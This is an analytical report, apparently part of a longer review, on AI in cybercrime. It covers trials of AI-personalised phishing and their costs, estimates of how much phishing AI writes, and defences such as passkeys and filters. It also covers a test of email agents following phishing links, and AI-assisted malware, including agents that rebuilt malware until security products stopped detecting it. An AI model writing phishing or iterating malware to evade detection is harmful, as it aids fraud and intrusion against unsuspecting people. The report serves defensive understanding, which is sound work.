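| Staff: generic, written by AI | 65 of 1,735 | 3.7% | 3–5% |
| Staff: personalised by AI | 330 of 3,177 | 10.4% | 9–11% |
| Staff: personalised by a person | 24 of 99 | 24.2% | 17–34% |

Czybik and colleagues report the rate for personalised AI messages as 10.0% of all messages sent. They base the rates for the other messages on those delivered, which would make the rate for personalised AI messages 10.4%.

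A confidence interval is the range of true rates that fit a result reasonably well. For a small group, a common choice is the Wilson interval, which depends on the observed rate p, the number of people n and a constant z, which is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For the 14 clicks among 26 volunteers, p is 0.538, and the middle of the interval is

(p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n) = (0.538 + 0.074) / 1.148 ≈ 0.53

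The distance from the middle to either end is

z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n) ≈ 0.18

The true click rate could therefore be anywhere from about 35% to 71%. AI and human experts had almost equal observed rates, but with groups this small, AI could really be almost 30 percentage points better or worse. Heiding and colleagues write that AI performed "on par" with human experts, but the data support only the weaker claim that the trial found no difference. The difference from the control group, however, is much too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

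The human experts were also at a disadvantage because they wrote one message for their whole group, while AI wrote a separate one for each person. A formatting mistake turned a large block of text into a link in 11 of the 24 copies of the experts' message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13. The researchers suggest that the mistake may have made the message look more human, but they accept that chance could explain the difference.

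In an earlier trial by the same group, reported in *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), messages written by people fooled more recipients than those written by AI. Czybik and colleagues put the click rates at up to 44% for AI and up to 79% for messages that people wrote using psychological techniques. AI may well have improved between the two trials, but the messages and participants also changed, so comparing the click rates is a poor way to measure its progress.

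### Why 54% and 10% can both be right

Chance alone can't explain the gap between the volunteers and the university staff. The lower end of the volunteers' interval, 35%, is three times the upper end of the staff's.

The most likely reason is that the two groups expected different things. The volunteers had signed up to receive emails suited to their interests, so a message about their own field was roughly what they expected. A week before the first phishing message, the staff had received a warning with training material and an instruction to delete anything suspicious. Czybik and colleagues cite an experiment in which people clicked more often without such a warning. The university had also run similar exercises before.

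How the researchers found people also matters. Many of the volunteers were students, whereas the university's employees included administrators and technicians. The volunteers had also told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field, which helped the software find the right person. It produced an accurate and useful profile in 88% of cases. For the staff, the software started with only an email address.

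The studies also used different models. Heiding and colleagues used two of the leading commercial models of 2024. Czybik and colleagues used small models on their own computer, partly to protect the employees' privacy and partly because a criminal might do the same to avoid detection. In a small side test with people who had agreed to take part, ChatGPT wrote better profiles than the local models.

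Spam filters probably don't explain the gap. The university let every message through, which if anything should have raised the staff's click rate. The volunteers' email providers filtered normally, but Heiding and colleagues had already reworded or dropped control messages that filters blocked in pilot tests.

Some people in both trials may never have seen their message. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, the 2024 preprint of the volunteer trial, reports that only 60 of the 101 volunteers clicked or claimed their gift within a week. The share fooled among people who read the message was therefore probably higher than the click rate.

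Neither percentage predicts what would happen in another organisation. The ratio between two kinds of message in the same trial is more likely to hold elsewhere, because a warning or a neglected inbox affects clicks on both. Among the volunteers, AI messages got 4.7 times as many clicks per person as the control message. The groups were small, so this ratio is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 14.

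Czybik and colleagues report that personalisation by AI multiplied the click rate among university staff by 2.74. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by their institute, BIFOLD, gives 2.4, which matches a comparison with only the human-written generic message. Both figures are probably too high, because most people who received a generic message had no public information online, and such people clicked less often. The fairer comparison is with the 600 employees who had public information and whom the researchers randomly chose to receive a generic message. Of the 547 whose message arrived, 32 (5.9%) clicked. Compared with that group, personalisation multiplied the click rate by about 1.8, with a 95% interval from about 1.25 to 2.5.

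The two trials' ratios therefore differ much less than their rates. A true ratio of about 2 would be consistent with both trials, although their comparison messages differed.

### Does fluent writing or personal detail make the difference?

Fluent writing by itself seems to fool few extra people. The university staff clicked on the generic message written by AI about as often as the one written by a person. This is weak evidence about writing in general, because the trial compared only one human text with one AI text, on different subjects. The human text also resembled messages from earlier training exercises, so some employees may have recognised it. Human-written messages in those exercises had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%, so the choice of audience and message can matter more than whether a person or AI wrote the message.

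Czybik and colleagues cite other large trials with roughly similar results. Mazal Bethany and colleagues found that AI could match human writers in a trial with 9,129 recipients at a university. In a trial by Marie Weinz and colleagues with 36,699 recipients in several organisations, AI messages sometimes did better than traditional ones. AI text probably makes little difference to a criminal who already writes well in the victim's language. It could help one who doesn't, but none of these trials compared AI with such a writer.

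The evidence for personalisation is better, because the comparison among staff with public information was randomised and large. The volunteers' explanations also support it. They mentioned personal details as a reason to trust the message in about 40% of answers in the two AI groups, compared with about 20% for the human experts' message and none for the control.

But more information about a person did not always help. Personalised AI messages fooled 12.7% of the employees with the least public information and 12.1% of the middle group, but only 6.3% of those with the most. Generic messages did nearly as well in that last group, where 10 of 183 people clicked (5.5%). Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models paraphrased long profiles too freely and lost the details that make a message personal. The evidence for this is thin, because the typical message to this group reused 17% of the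 words in the profile, compared with 18% in the other groups. Another possible explanation is that people with large public profiles receive more unsolicited mail and are harder to impress.

Francia and colleagues separated the levels of personal detail more cleanly. The lowest level named only the participant's workplace, and each higher level added more detail to the one before.

| Details available to the model | How convincing (0–100) | Would open the link |
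|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Plus name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Plus responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Plus a colleague and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Stated willingness to click rose by about a third from the lowest level to the highest, and only the highest level differed clearly from the lowest. But respondents knew that every message was simulated phishing, and they only said what they would do. The survey is therefore more useful for comparing the levels than for estimating how many people would fall for any of them. It also had no human-written messages, so it can't show whether a person would have used the same details better.

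The participants' comments show why personalisation can fail. About a third of their remarks on personal detail were negative, usually because the detail was wrong or too vague. One participant received a message about lesson plans but had never written any. Others objected that their employer would have called or used the company's chat program. It is harder for a model to learn how someone's office works than to find their job title on the web.

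A person still used personal information better than AI did. The senior researcher, who had the same kind of public information as the models and seven minutes per message, fooled 24.2% of recipients. Czybik and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on what better models might achieve, but one writer's hurried work doesn't establish such a limit, and a current model might do better.

### What a personalised message costs

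The clearest change is in price. Czybik and colleagues spent about $120 to produce 4,010 personalised messages, or 3 cents each. That covers $20 for web searches and an estimated $100 for about 50 hours on a rented graphics processor. Heiding and colleagues paid commercial providers about 4 cents per message and estimate another cent for the web domains that senders must keep replacing.

A person is much slower than the AI. Heiding and colleagues took about 34 minutes per target when they did the whole job by hand for four people. Having a person check and correct the AI's work took under three minutes but did not measurably improve the click rate, which was 56% with human help and 54% without it.

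Although people write better messages, AI messages cost less per click. The senior researcher spent 700 minutes on 100 messages and got 24 clicks, or about 29 minutes per click. At the average American wage of $34.55 an hour, which Heiding and colleagues use, each click cost about $17. At their estimate of the global average wage, $2.25 an hour, each cost about $1.10. The AI messages to the same university cost about 30 cents per click. A criminal who wants many victims would therefore choose AI, though one targeting a particular finance director may still prefer a skilled writer.

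Such a criminal could also send everyone the same message for almost nothing. In the fairer comparison among the staff, personalising 100 messages costs about $3 and produces about 4.5 extra clicks, or roughly 66 cents per extra click. Personalising is worth the money only if an extra click earns more than that on average.

In Heiding and colleagues' economic model, the expected profit from a message, before labour and the cost of building the software, is

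m × p × q − c

Here m is the money from a successful theft, p is the chance of a click, q is the chance that a click leads to a theft, and c is the cost of the message. The researchers used an industry estimate of $136 for m. They found no credible figure for q, so they used the median rate at which clicks in marketing lead to a sale, 2.35%. On those assumptions a click is worth $3.20, so personalisation easily pays for itself.

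A 5-cent message would bring an expected profit of about $1.67 at the volunteers' click rate of 54%, but only about 28 cents at the staff's 10.4%. Heiding and colleagues' estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable therefore depends on unusually receptive volunteers and on a borrowed value of q. Their finding that AI beats manual work is more robust, because it held for every value of q they tried, from 0.6% to 7.9%.

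The amounts behind the $136 average also vary enormously. The FBI's 2025 figures for business email compromise work out at about $123,000 per complaint. If personalised messages mostly help criminals reach such victims, the model greatly understates the value of those messages.

### What a click does not measure

Nobody in these trials lost a password or money, because the links led to pages that explained the study or the training exercise. Some people who clicked might have closed a real phishing page without typing anything. Someone who believes a personalised message may be more willing to enter a password than someone who opens a generic one out of curiosity. If so, the click rates understate the effect of personalisation, but the trials give no evidence either way.

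*Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) describes an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that recommends measuring leaked credentials and reports to the security team as well as clicks. Reports matter because one alert employee can warn everyone else. In Francia and colleagues' survey, among people who would not open a message's link, the share who would report the message fell from 37% at the lowest level of personal detail to 28% at the highest. More of them would have deleted it instead, which protects only the recipient.

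The number of recipients also affects how much a click rate matters. Suppose a criminal needs only one employee to click, and each decides independently. With ten recipients, the chance of at least one click is about 45% at the generic rate of 5.9% and about 67% at the personalised rate of 10.4%. With 100 recipients, it is above 99% in both cases, so a large employer has to expect some clicks from either kind of message. Personalisation helps the criminal most when the group is small or when the criminal needs many victims.

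All the trials tested single messages, but a real fraud may continue for days. An agent can answer a doubtful reply, as the AI personas on the dating apps did in millions of messages. To measure the effect of such conversations properly, researchers would have to let AI hold them with unsuspecting people, and ethical approval for that would be hard to get. Even for single messages, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) relied on people's ratings, because its researchers thought that testing AI-written messages on their intended targets would raise serious ethical concerns.

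The models are also out of date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Phi-4 all came out in 2024, and none of these trials used a leading model from late 2026. Newer models would probably do better on the two weaknesses that Francia's participants and Czybik's data pointed to, which were mistakes about a person's job and trouble following a long profile. They might also refuse more often to write the messages, although a criminal can avoid some refusals by using an open-weight model.

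## How common is AI-written phishing, and which defences work?

According to the best available estimate, AI wrote about half of all spam by April 2025, but only about a seventh of the messages used in targeted business fraud. These figures are uncertain because researchers can't see how an email was produced, as CybersecAsia noted, and have to infer from the text whether AI wrote it.

### Estimating the AI share

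The estimate comes from a paper at the 2025 Internet Measurement Conference. Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda, which sells email security, studied malicious and unwanted emails from February 2022 to April 2025. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) explains how they calibrated their detectors. People almost certainly wrote the emails sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the share of those emails that a detector labels as AI-written is its false-positive rate.

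Many detectors measure how predictable each word is and how much the sentences vary, according to the security company LevelBlue. AI text tends to be more predictable and more uniform. Suppose a detector flags a share f of all emails, wrongly flags a share r of those written by people, and catches a share t of those written by AI. The true AI share, p, is then

p = (f − r) / (t − r)

Suppose a detector flags 15% of all emails, wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones and catches 90% of AI-written ones. The AI share is then about 16%. But the false-positive rate is measured on emails written in 2022. If people have since begun to write more like chatbots, it might now be 5%, which would lower the AI share to 12%. The detection rate is even less certain, because researchers have to estimate it from AI emails they generate themselves. If the detector catches only 60% of the AI emails criminals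 produce, and the false-positive rate is still 1%, the AI share rises to 24%.

The problem will probably get worse. Sublime Security, another email security company, cites a proof by Sadasivan and colleagues that even the best possible detector becomes less accurate as AI text becomes more like human text. In the formula, t and r move closer together, so a small error in either changes the result more.

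The researchers put the AI share at 51% for spam and 14% for business email compromise, and regard both as conservative. Barracuda notes that business email compromise requires precision, since it usually targets one senior person. Part of the difference may also come from the detection method, because these messages are often short and give a detector little text to analyse. AI emails were more formal and had fewer errors than human ones, but conveyed no more urgency. Some were reworded versions of the same message, apparently to test which worked best. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) reports that Wei Hao, the lead author, concluded that attackers mainly use AI to improve their writing and not to change their strategy.

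### Newer figures from security firms

More recent estimates come from companies that see different mail and use different methods.

| Company | What it can see | What it sells | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barracuda | Unwanted mail its systems detected | Email security | AI wrote 51% of spam and 14% of business fraud in April 2025 |
| Hoxhunt | Phishing that got past filters and that employees reported | Staff training | Signs of AI in 4% of phishing in November 2025, 56% in December and 40% in January 2026 |
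| KnowBe4 | Attacks recorded by its email and collaboration products | Staff training, filters and agent security | 86% of phishing "AI driven" over six months, published in April 2026 |
| Proofpoint | Mail sent to its customers, and the criminal groups it tracks | Filters, staff training and AI security | Criminals' use of AI is often sloppy |

According to *Phishing Trends Report* (Baker and Cartier, 2026), Hoxhunt's analysts looked for signs of AI such as coloured boxes, emojis, formal language and neatly labelled sections in a message's code. These signs suggest that AI produced a template, but a person can copy a template thousands of times. A jump from 4% to 56% in one month is therefore more likely to come from a few large campaigns than from most criminals adopting AI at once. The November sample was also smaller than the others.

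KnowBe4 (2026) announced its 86% figure without defining "AI driven". Its *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2026) lists addressing the recipient by name among the techniques that AI scales up, although ordinary mailing software has done this for decades. KnowBe4's six-month period overlaps with Hoxhunt's three-month period, but none of Hoxhunt's figures comes near 86%, so the two companies can't be measuring the same thing. A broader definition that includes using AI to research the victim could explain much of the difference, since Hoxhunt counted only traces of AI in the message and the page it linked to.

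Other claims of more than 80% add little evidence, because the figures are so close that they may well be one estimate repeated. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-written phishing, quotes an industry figure of 82.6%. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026) reports that the software company Kaseya relied on industry research giving 83%. AutoSPF quotes the EU's cybersecurity agency as writing that the share was "reportedly" above 80%.

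AI's share of phishing has grown, but the number of phishing websites has barely changed. The *Phishing Activity Trends Report* from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, counted 3.8 million phishing websites in 2025, up slightly from 3.76 million in 2024. The count for the second quarter of 2026 was 1.07 million, 10% more than in the first quarter but 5% fewer than a year earlier. Criminals seem to have used AI mostly to replace their own writing. However, many emails can link to one website, so these counts would miss an increase in messages.

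### Proofpoint's sceptical view

Proofpoint's *2026: The Year of AI Slop* (4 December 2026) contrasts warnings about AI-assisted criminals with a "much sloppier" reality. Proofpoint researcher Selena Larson had made the case in more detail at a conference in November, where she called the idea that AI automatically makes attackers better "marketing nonsense", according to *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026). Her main example was TA4903, a group that impersonates US government bodies. Since it began using AI, its emails have often failed to match their subject lines or attachments, and some have had no text. Its fake websites now look alike, which makes them easier to recognise.

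Other Proofpoint publications sound more alarming. The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) describes AI-written phishing that avoids familiar warning signs and presents Proofpoint's method for detecting it. Proofpoint's *Europe's Threat Landscape in 2026* (2026), published on the day of Larson's talk, describes criminal campaigns as "increasingly sophisticated and localised". TechRadar's *European cyber threats are growing much faster than other regions* covers a Proofpoint report that AI lets criminals operate on an unprecedented scale.

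These claims are mostly compatible. Larson accepts that AI makes campaigns faster and larger, but disputes claims about their quality. Hoxhunt found that automatic personalisation often fails and leaves placeholder text where the victim's details should be, which partly supports her, but it also found that mass phishing became more polished during 2025. Larson's examples are also weaker evidence than they appear, because researchers recognise AI most easily when it goes wrong. A well-made AI email looks like a competent person wrote it, so sloppy cases will be over-represented among the known ones.

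The trials in the previous section suggest that fluent text alone fools few extra people, though Czybik and colleagues found that personal details increase clicks. For a company choosing its defences, the exact share of phishing written by AI matters less than whether those defences depend on a message's wording. AI companies can refuse requests and close accounts, but the recipient's own defences have to stop the messages that still arrive.

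### Checking the sender

A fraudster can type any address into an email's "From" line. Three standards let the receiving mail server check that address. With SPF, the owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address, publishes a list of servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server signs each message, and the receiving server checks the signature against a public key published under the domain. DMARC requires at least one of these checks to succeed for the domain in the "From" line. It also lets the domain's owner ask receiving servers to reject messages that fail.

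These checks don't examine the text, so better writing can't defeat them. But they only prove which domain sent the message, not that the sender is honest. A criminal can register a similar-looking domain and set up all three standards correctly, or use a free email account. Baker and Cartier report that gmail.com accounted for 20% of the sender domains in malicious emails in 2025.

Criminals also send phishing through genuine services such as PayPal and Zoom. KnowBe4 (2025) found that this abuse rose by 67% during the year and that the messages always passed DMARC. Messages sent from an account that a criminal has taken over also pass. According to SME Channels' *AI-Powered Phishing and Stealth Email Attacks Surge Globally* (2026), Barracuda found that 34% of companies have at least one account takeover every month.

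### Filters and AI detectors

A filter next decides whether the message reaches the inbox. It shouldn't block a message just because AI wrote it, since honest people use AI to write too. Chen and colleagues point out that recognising AI authorship is different from recognising deception. A filter can also examine the links, the attachments and the sender's history. Cloudflare, which sells email filtering, argues in *Dispelling the Generative AI fear* that examining every part of an email keeps good wording from misleading its models.

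Phishing emails often make claims that can be disproved. *PiMRef* (2025) describes a promising detector that checks these claims against known facts. If a sender claims to be a bank but writes from an address the bank doesn't use, the detector can reject the email however well it is written. This works less well when the sender claims no known identity or uses a stolen account.

Language models can also judge emails directly. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested three of them in four languages. A false alarm here is a legitimate email that the model labelled as phishing:

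| Model | Phishing caught, English | False alarms, English | False alarms, Bangla | False alarms, Chinese | False alarms, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 88.9% | 2.4% | 30.6% | 17.1% | 24.7% |
| GPT-4o | 88.9% | 10.0% | 12.9% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Grok-3 | 100% | 24.1% | 44.1% | 44.7% | 41.2% |

Claude would wrongly flag two or three of every 100 legitimate emails in English, but about 31 in Bangla. These differences in false alarms are large enough to take seriously. The detection rates are much weaker evidence, because all the percentages fit a test with just 9 phishing emails and 170 legitimate ones. If the test was that size, an 88.9% detection rate means catching eight of the nine phishing emails, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 98%. A program that let every email through would also have been 95% accurate on a test that size.

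General-purpose chatbots are inconsistent at detecting phishing. Bartell (2026) gave ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini the same emails six times. ChatGPT accepted all of them, but its scores varied widely. Copilot was accurate on the smaller number it processed, and Gemini often returned incomplete or malformed answers. Models may be more useful for improving filters. Cloudflare uses them to sort phishing by type, then collects more examples of the types its filters miss.

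OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) reports that Barracuda's researchers found more than a million phishing emails that had got past both conventional and AI filters. That is a large number, but it doesn't show what share of phishing gets through.

### Does staff training help?

Companies that sell training report large improvements. KnowBe4 (2026) announced in July that a year of training reduces susceptibility to phishing by 79%, to 4.2%, based on 42 million simulated attacks. Hoxhunt claims an 87% reduction in malicious clicks.

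Controlled trials of training are far less encouraging. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) summarises a trial by Rozema and Davis with 12,511 employees, in which neither lectures nor interactive training significantly reduced clicks. A trial of this size would almost certainly have detected a 79% fall. In another trial, published in 2025, Grant Ho and colleagues followed about 19,500 employees of a California health system for eight months and found that training lowered the failure rate by only 1.7% on average.

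The companies' figures compare the same customers before and after training. Those figures could improve because employees learn to recognise the company's simulated messages without getting better at spotting real ones, or because organisations that do badly drop out. A trial avoids these problems by comparing trained and untrained employees over the same period. The two trials are better evidence than the sellers' figures, though they don't prove that all training is useless, and a different course might work better. An employer shouldn't count on training to stop most attacks.

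Training can still teach people what to do when they are unsure. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Ask a security trainer*, AI has made phishing more effective and widespread, but the defences are largely the same. An employee who calls the supposed sender back on a known number doesn't need to judge the writing. A second message from the supposed sender doesn't verify the first. KnowBe4 found that 17% of phishing attacks on Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat service, began with an email, and seeing the same name in both places can feel like confirmation.

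### Why passkeys work

If the television owner follows a link in a perfect imitation of the shop's email and types a password into a false login page, the criminal receives it. A one-time code from a phone often doesn't help, because the false page can relay the password and code to the real shop and capture the session. KnowBe4 reports that the use of such relays to steal Microsoft 365 logins rose by 139% between September 2025 and March 2026.

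A passkey is a private key that the owner's device, or a password manager, keeps for one particular website. Logging in works like the signed challenge that proves an owner's identity to an agent, with an added check of the web address:

1. When the owner registers, the device creates a pair of keys for the shop's web address and gives the shop the public one.
2. At each login, the browser tells the device which address is really open, and the device looks for a passkey that belongs to that address.
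3. If it finds one, it signs the shop's challenge together with the address.

On the false page, step 2 fails because the device has no passkey for that address. Relaying the real shop's challenge does not help the criminal, because the browser uses the page's actual address. An owner who is convinced by the email still has nothing to type in or read out over the phone. Software compares the addresses, so the quality of the writing makes no difference.

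Several attacks still work when people use passkeys. Criminals can use a weaker login method if the site accepts one, or steal a session after a genuine login. A person can also log in to the real site and then give a hostile app permission to read their mail. KnowBe4's *2026 Phishing Threat Trends Report, Vol. 8* (2026) describes attackers who "steal permissions instead of passwords". Passkeys also don't stop an email from persuading an accountant to pay a false invoice, because the accountant is properly logged in.

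### Limiting what a stolen account can do

A company with hundreds of employees has to expect that criminals will sometimes take over an account. Least privilege limits the damage, as it does for agents. If an employee in the sales department can't open payroll files, a criminal who takes over that employee's account can't open them either.

The company can also require a fresh passkey signature for the actions a thief is most likely to want, such as changing a supplier's bank details or forwarding all incoming mail, so that a stolen session is not enough. Letting only administrators approve new apps blocks many attacks that trick employees into granting an app access to their accounts. Requiring two people to approve large payments separately also protects the company when an employee is deceived but their account has not been stolen. All these limits slow work down, so they suit rare, high-risk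 actions better than everyday ones.

### When an agent reads the email

An email assistant may process a phishing message before its owner sees it. If the assistant treats an ordinary fake security warning as real, it may open the link and try to log in, even if the message contains no hidden instructions.

Litvak tested how often AI models follow phishing links, using 1,000 synthetic phishing emails with real malicious links and 1,000 synthetic legitimate emails. Eleven models each decided whether to follow or block the link in every email under ten different sets of standing instructions, for a total of 220,000 decisions. GPT-4o-mini followed the links in under 1% of the phishing emails when its instructions put security first, and in 97% when they put efficiency first. A company could therefore choose a suitable model and still undo its protection by adding an instruction to be quick and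 helpful.

Stricter instructions were only a partial solution. The best ones told models to compare the sender's domain with the link's, and models using them caught up to 93.7% of phishing with 3.8% false alarms. But the two domains matched in 98.4% of the legitimate emails in the test. Real companies often link to other firms' sites, and legitimate emails that did so caused many more false alarms. Detection fell by up to half when the phishing sender and the link used the same fraudulent domain, because the models correctly followed a flawed rule. Narrow rules also made some capable models worse, by as much as 19 percentage points, apparently because the models stopped considering other signs of phishing.

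Instructions that work for one model can be unusable for another. The same permission to override the domain rule raised the false-alarm rate by 2.6 percentage points for one model and 65 for another. After Litvak penalised false alarms, only 4 of the 110 combinations of model and instructions looked fit for use.

The 97% figure comes from one small, older model under unfavourable instructions, so it doesn't predict how a current assistant would behave. Half the test emails were phishing, unlike in a normal inbox, and the models had no tools for looking anything up. Litvak suggests giving agents such tools, for example to check a domain's age or whether others have reported it.

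An agent's logins, like a person's, need protection that doesn't depend on its judgement. A password manager that releases each password only at the web address saved with it won't give the password to a fake page, even if a phishing email has fooled the agent. This protection fails if the owner has pasted the password into the chat, because the agent can then type it anywhere.

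## What malicious code has AI been used to write?

Criminals and state-backed hackers have used AI to write password stealers, scripts that map a company's network, and ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Attackers often deliver such code by phishing. Besides using AI to write malware, they can build malware that sends requests to a model while it runs, or have an agent carry out the break-in.

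### Written by AI, guided by AI or run by AI

Several research teams concluded that the makers of FunkSec, a ransomware program from January 2025, wrote part of it with a language model, according to Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). FunkSec switched off Windows's built-in protection, deleted backup copies and left a ransom note, all of which ransomware did before language models existed.

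Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine in June 2025. The malware was disguised as an image generator. In the background, it got commands from an open-weight model on a public hosting service, ran them to collect documents and details about the infected computer, and sent the results to the attackers. Google had not seen malware query a model during a live operation before.

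In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which an agent carried out much of the intrusion. The attackers, whom Anthropic calls GTG-1002, broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains that the agent ran the commands itself and decided what to do next and which data to collect.

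Defenders have different opportunities in the three cases. Once someone has written a program like FunkSec, the model's provider can no longer do anything about it. PROMPTSTEAL needs a working connection to a model every time it runs. An agent's provider may be able to watch an intrusion as it happens, unless the attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines.

### Malware that calls a model

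Most known malware of this kind is experimental:

| Name | What the model does | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Writes commands that collect documents and system details | Used against Ukraine |
| QUIETVAULT | Searches for more secrets, using AI tools already on the victim's computer | Used in real attacks |
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrites the malware's code to avoid recognition | Experimental |
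| PROMPTLOCK | Writes code that finds, copies and encrypts files | Proof of concept |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | Chooses the next action | None confirmed |

Google found that PROMPTFLUX could not yet compromise a victim's computer or network. In one version, its author had switched off the part that replaces the program's own code.

The newest example is CLOSEDQUORUM. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026), a report from Cisco's Talos security group, describes it as a Windows program meant to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Up to four commercial models vote on the program's next action. According to *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (Markovic, 2026), they choose from a fixed menu of actions, such as stealing data or making sure the malware survives a restart, and DeepSeek's choice wins a tie. The menu makes the models' task easier because the malware's author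 has already written the code for each action.

Ordinary malware usually receives commands from a server that the attacker controls, and defenders can block that server's address. CLOSEDQUORUM relies on AI companies instead, and they can cancel the keys it uses. Its requests may also look odd on an office computer where no other program contacts four AI services. Talos has not seen the whole system work, because the public copy contains dummy keys. It linked the developer to posts about payment card fraud on criminal forums.

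Calling a model also leaves traces in the malware. PROMPTSTEAL contains its requests for commands, though not the finished commands that a scanner might recognise. Talos has released CAIRN, a tool that searches data about a file for such requests and for the addresses of AI services, without running the file.

### 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. One account could appear in several of these rows:

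| Help sought from the model | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67.3% (560) |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening a computer's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving from one computer to others in a network | 6.5% (54) |

Most of these people used AI to prepare for an attack, and few used it to move around inside a victim's network. Anthropic was most concerned about those few, whose average risk score was 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all the accounts. Part of the gap may arise because the scoring gives extra weight to such activities.

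The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Requests also shifted slightly from building tools towards work inside networks. Requests to find the user accounts on a system, for example, rose by 8.9%.

However, the study covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, and only those with enough detail to classify what they did. It probably excludes people who asked two questions and left, as well as skilled attackers who escaped notice or used an open-weight model. Four-fifths of the accounts used the coding agent Claude Code, so it isn't surprising that writing malware ranked first. The study can't show what share of attackers use AI, or how many of the 560 produced working malware.

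Some of the rise could also come from changes in which accounts Anthropic caught and documented, and Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic had become about 2.5 times better at catching and documenting the riskier accounts, relative to the others, the share would have risen from 33% to 56% without any change in the attackers. That would be a big improvement in six months, so it probably isn't the whole explanation.

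### Adding risks instead of multiplying them

Anthropic's risk score combines the threat a person poses, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack that lacks one of them will fail. Anthropic adds its three parts. In this invented example, each part gets up to 10 points, all parts count equally, and both totals run from 0 to 100:

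| Case | Threat | Model's help | Harm | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal builds working malware but has no known victim | 8 | 9 | 0 | 57 | 0 |
| A beginner experiments and accidentally creates a program that can spread by itself | 0 | 9 | 7 | 53 | 0 |
| A petty criminal gets a little help and does a little damage | 4 | 4 | 4 | 40 | 6 |

Adding the scores for the criminal who built malware gives (8 + 9 + 0) / 30 × 100, or about 57. Multiplying them gives zero because nobody has suffered harm yet. A company that investigated the highest multiplied scores first would start with the petty criminal and ignore the other two.

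Adding suits a provider that wants to intervene before there are victims, but it can give a high score to an attack with no chance of success. The rise from 33% to 56% therefore reflects how worrying the accounts looked to Anthropic, not how much damage they did.

### Tools that agents rebuilt after detection

In September 2026 Anthropic described an espionage group it calls GTG-20006 and links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state-backed group. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them Ukrainian and European government bodies or companies that make military drones. It stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority.

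The group's agents checked whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents kept changing and rebuilding the malware until it went undetected, then prepared the new version for use. The human operators mostly stepped in to improve the agents' instructions.

Espionage groups have always replaced tools that defenders recognised, but this used to take a programmer's time, so each new detection made more work for the attacker. Anthropic argues that AI shifts the burden back onto defenders, because capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", change their tools faster than defenders can respond. That caution is appropriate because, although the case shows that a group automated the whole cycle, Anthropic gives no figure for how long a rebuild took or how long the new version stayed hidden on victims' computers.

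Another attacker has worked the same way as GTG-20006. Sophos, a security company, examined a device that held partly AI-generated tools and a test laboratory where the attacker repeatedly tried malware against products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft.

### A clumsy script

Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* describes an intrusion by a much less capable attacker. On 3 June 2026, the attacker logged in to a company's server with stolen credentials and, within minutes, ran a script that listed the users and computers on the company's network. About half an hour later, the attacker brought in a legitimate file-copying program that criminals often use to steal data.

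The script's title included "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED", which suggests that the attacker had pasted several error messages back into a chatbot. The script tried five ways of finding the network's main server, and the last one still contained an example name that the attacker was supposed to replace. It also produced a colourful report on the data it had collected, which was of little use for stealing data.

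Huntress concludes that AI had not changed the attack, which followed a familiar pattern. The script was unique, though, so a security product that looked only for known files would have missed it. Both points are convincing, but Huntress recognised the script as AI-written by its faults, so this one case can't show how good AI-written scripts usually are.

### How much of it reaches victims?

Unit 42, the research group of security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. Only 12 (3%) had appeared on the company's customers' computers. Most of the rest were demonstrations, tests of security products or ordinary malware with an AI company's name on it. Some of the ransomware samples demanded payment to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can collect the money.

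Not all of the 12 contain AI-written code. Unit 42 included one because it arrived alongside lures that used AI brands. The most widespread, a fake recipe-finding app that reached more than 50 organisations, counts as a disguised AI application. Seven were versions of FunkSec.

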